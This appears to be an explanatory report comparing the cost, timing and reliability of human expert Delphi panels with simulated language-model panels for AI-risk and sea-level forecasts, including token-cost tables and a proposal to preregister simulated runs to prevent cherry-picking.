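Involve rates the financial cost as low because a remote survey needs no venue or travel, but this assumes experts give their time for little or nothing. Lorenz and Fritz write that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. If each expert charged $300 an hour and spent an hour on each round, the smallest panel Rowe and Wright recommend (five people, two rounds) would cost $3,000, and the largest (20 people, three rounds) would cost $18,000. Staff time is extra. Gordon wants organisers to approach each expert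 individually, without form letters, and senior researchers to read every questionnaire, which would mean reading 60 for the larger panel.

Costs can go much higher. For a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

Dropout adds to the organisers' work. If 20% of invited experts take part and 79% of those finish, as in the 272-expert study, organisers who want 20 people in the last round have to invite about 130 so that about 25 start. Speed and Metwally cite a review that found dropout above 90% in some Delphi studies.

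Experts' limited time also restricts what researchers can ask. For each risk they rated, participants in the 272-expert study had to give ten numbers on severity, 14 on the vulnerability and responsibility of different groups, and 14 on sectors of the economy. Someone who rated eight or nine risks had over 300 numbers to fill in. Saeri and colleagues write that dividing the risks more finely would have overburdened the panel, which is partly why state weapons programmes and lone criminals share a category. Researchers could ask a simulated panel about each separately without taking up more of experts' time.

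### Nine months from first answers to publication

The 272 experts first answered in September 2025 and finished in November, and the paper came out in June 2026. By then, about nine months, or 15%, of the five-year period they were forecasting had passed.

AI can change a great deal in that time. In the Cybench results that Lorenz and Fritz used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 20% of the computer-security tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, solved 60% (Murray and colleagues give 55%). The experts' last round was also about seven months old when the paper appeared, so some of the evidence behind their risk estimates had probably gone out of date. This doesn't mean that the estimates should have tripled.

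The three rounds took up about three months of the nine-month delay, so even if the panel had answered instantly, about six months of analysis, writing and review would have remained. Organisers who want more current forecasts could publish the numbers as soon as the last round closes and the full paper later.

### The bill for a simulated panel

Lorenz and Fritz report spending about $530 on the runs in their paper, and about $1,200 including preliminary and discarded runs. These are their figures for repeating the three human studies:

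| Study repeated | Model | Calls to the model | Reported cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | GPT-5.1 | 55 | $1.69 | 5.0 |
| Ransomware | GPT-5.1 | 100 | $10.94 | 10.7 |
| Ransomware | Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | $75.59 | 10.8 |
| Sea level | GPT-5.1 | 270 | $16.99 | 23.5 |
| Sea level | Claude Opus 4.1 | 270 | $74.01 | 13.2 |

For each of the 50 ransomware estimates, running both rounds with all five panelists cost about 22 cents with GPT-5.1 and $1.51 with Claude Opus 4.1.

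The malicious-software study can be compared directly with human experts, because SaferAI scheduled 15 minutes per question for its experts. At that pace, five experts answering all five questions would spend a total of 6.25 hours, which would cost $1,875 at $300 an hour. The simulated panel of five cost $1.69, about a thousandth as much. Neither figure includes the cost of preparing the study.

The reported costs for GPT-5.1 may be too high. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. For the BountyBench test, Lorenz and Fritz list 5.98 million output tokens for GPT-5.1 and 5.82 million reasoning tokens. The first number almost certainly includes the second, because otherwise the model would have written about 10,000 tokens for each short answer. But the reported cost matches OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.1 ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million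 output tokens) only if the reasoning tokens are counted twice. Counting them once reduces the cost of the ransomware run to about $8.70, or 17 cents per estimate, and the total for the reported runs to about $400.

Most of the Claude bill was for input, because the model had to reread each simulated expert's earlier answers with every new question. In the ransomware study, Claude Opus 4.1 read 4.56 million tokens and wrote 0.10 million. The reported costs imply prices of about $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, so input accounted for about $68 of the $76. Starting each question afresh would be cheaper, but a simulated expert might then contradict its earlier answers.

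Model prices change often, but anyone can recalculate the bill from the token counts. The Claude run used 4.56 million input tokens and 0.10 million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 launched in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which would reduce the cost of the run to about $25, or 51 cents per estimate. However, a newer model may use more tokens. On BountyBench, GPT-5.1 cost more than Claude Opus 4.1 despite its lower token prices, because it did far more reasoning before each answer.

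### What the bill leaves out

SaferAI's researchers had built the risk model and written the worksheets before they ran the simulated ransomware panels. Anyone starting a new study would have to do both first, which takes about as long for a simulated panel as for a human one.

Someone also has to check the answers. A simulated ransomware panel can produce up to 500 rationales over two rounds. Reading all 500 at one a minute would take more than eight hours and, at $50 an hour, cost over $400, many times the GPT-5.1 bill. Another model can do some of the reading. Lorenz and Fritz paid $11.81 to have a model sort 1,862 rationales, less than a cent each, though the sorting explained little.

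Rerunning a reworded version of the misread ransom question at all five levels would cost about $1 with GPT-5.1 and $8 with Claude Opus 4.1, at the average price per estimate. Finding the mistake was harder, because it required comparing the simulated answers with those of nine human specialists and then reading the models' reasoning.

If every new subject needs a human panel to test the simulated one, the first study will cost more than a human Delphi alone. The saving comes from later updates. Suppose a human panel costs $18,000, and each simulated run costs $1,000 including staff time. One human panel and ten simulated updates would cost $28,000, compared with $198,000 for 11 human panels. (These figures are invented, and the human check would itself go out of date as AI changed.)

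### Have hybrid panels saved any time?

Nello and colleagues write in the abstract of their trial that AI assistance substantially reduced manual workload. But they didn't measure workload, cost or the time each revision took, and they acknowledge later in the paper that they can't make formal claims about savings. Checking a draft plausibly takes less time than writing one, but people still had to check every AI revision, and somebody had to build the system.

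Even a large time saving on revisions might not have shortened the study much, because both groups had the same two weeks to answer and AI did not speed up the panelists. If the two rounds took four weeks and rewriting the statements took one, cutting the rewriting to a day would shorten the process from 35 days to 29.

Speed and Metwally write that Gemini "accelerated saturation". Saturation is the point at which another expert adds no new kinds of reasoning. Their panels reached it before the sixth expert, but the study had no panel without AI for comparison, so Gemini may have made no difference. Their design probably saves time compared with a large Delphi, mainly because it uses six senior experts and one round, and an organiser could make both of those changes without AI.

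The design also leaves people with a lot of work. If six experts each gave a reason for all 143 statements on endurance running, they would write 858 reasons. At two minutes per statement, each expert would need nearly five hours. The facilitator sorted the reasons by hand, including those from eight less experienced participants. If Gemini makes long questionnaires easier to prepare, it could add to the experts' work.

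A fair test would randomly assign similar panels to work with or without AI, then record how many hours organisers, facilitators and experts spend and how many days pass between the first draft and the published result. It would also need to compare the quality of the answers, since leaving out the best objection may not be worth the time saved.

### Updating a forecast with new evidence

Organisers rarely have the money to bring human experts back to update their answers after a study closes, but a simulated panel can answer again whenever the evidence changes. At the reported prices, updating all 50 ransomware estimates every month would cost about $131 a year with GPT-5.1 and $907 with Claude Opus 4.1. An organiser could also change one assumption at a time, such as the strength of a company's defences, to see which ones affect the result.

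Lorenz and Fritz's original GPT-5.1 run of a sea-level study cost $17 and took 24 minutes. The human study it copied used 22 experts. In a rerun, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%, depending on the year and warming scenario.

The size of the change is hard to justify from the evidence. The new observations covered only three to six years, and for each ice sheet they differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, less than the measurement uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz present the rerun only to show that a panel can take in new evidence.

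Some of the fall could also be chance, since simulated panels give slightly different answers each time. The shared direction of the medians is limited evidence against chance, because each panelist could refer back to its earlier answers and one low estimate may have lowered the later ones. Running the panel several times with the old briefing and several times with the new one would separate the effect of the evidence from chance. At about $17 per run, ten runs with each briefing would cost about $340.

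### Choosing the run that suits

The low price also makes it easy to keep running a panel until it gives a convenient answer. Suppose a panel's estimates of some risk average 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs, which is about how much Barrett and colleagues' safety-case panel varied. In 20 runs, the highest estimate will typically be about 59% and the lowest about 41%. At 22 cents each, all 20 runs cost $4.40. A company that wants to release a model could accurately report the 41% result, and a campaigner against the release could accurately report the 59% one.

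An analyst can get a much wider choice of answers by changing the settings. For the number of ransomware attackers, switching from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.1 raised the answer from 27 to 175. Two options each for the model, the personas, the wording, the number of rounds and the way of combining answers already give 32 versions of the same study.

This can happen without dishonesty. An analyst who gets a surprising answer will look for a fault in the prompt, fix it and run the panel again, but will check an answer that looks right less closely. Lorenz and Fritz had a good reason to reword the ransom question, and they published the results for both wordings. But if researchers correct only the questions on which simulated and human panels disagree, the panels will appear to agree more than they do.

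They spent about $670 on preliminary and discarded runs, more than on the runs in the paper. Researchers need trial runs to fix their prompts and software, so this spending isn't evidence that they selected which results to report. But if a company submitted a simulated risk estimate to a regulator, the regulator would need to know what had happened in the discarded runs.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with clinical trials, and they address it by registering their plans before they collect data. Organisers of a simulated panel could do the same, recording the questions, the briefing, the exact version of the model, the personas, the number of rounds and runs, and the rule for combining answers. They could still test their prompts beforehand, preferably on different questions. Afterwards they should publish every run and explain why they stopped or rejected any. In the example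 above, the average of all 20 runs would typically be within about one percentage point of 50%, whichever side paid for them.

A regulator could also run the panel itself, using its own briefing and a model from a different company. It would need the original model to repeat the company's study exactly, and the developer may have withdrawn that model. Models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, avoid this problem.
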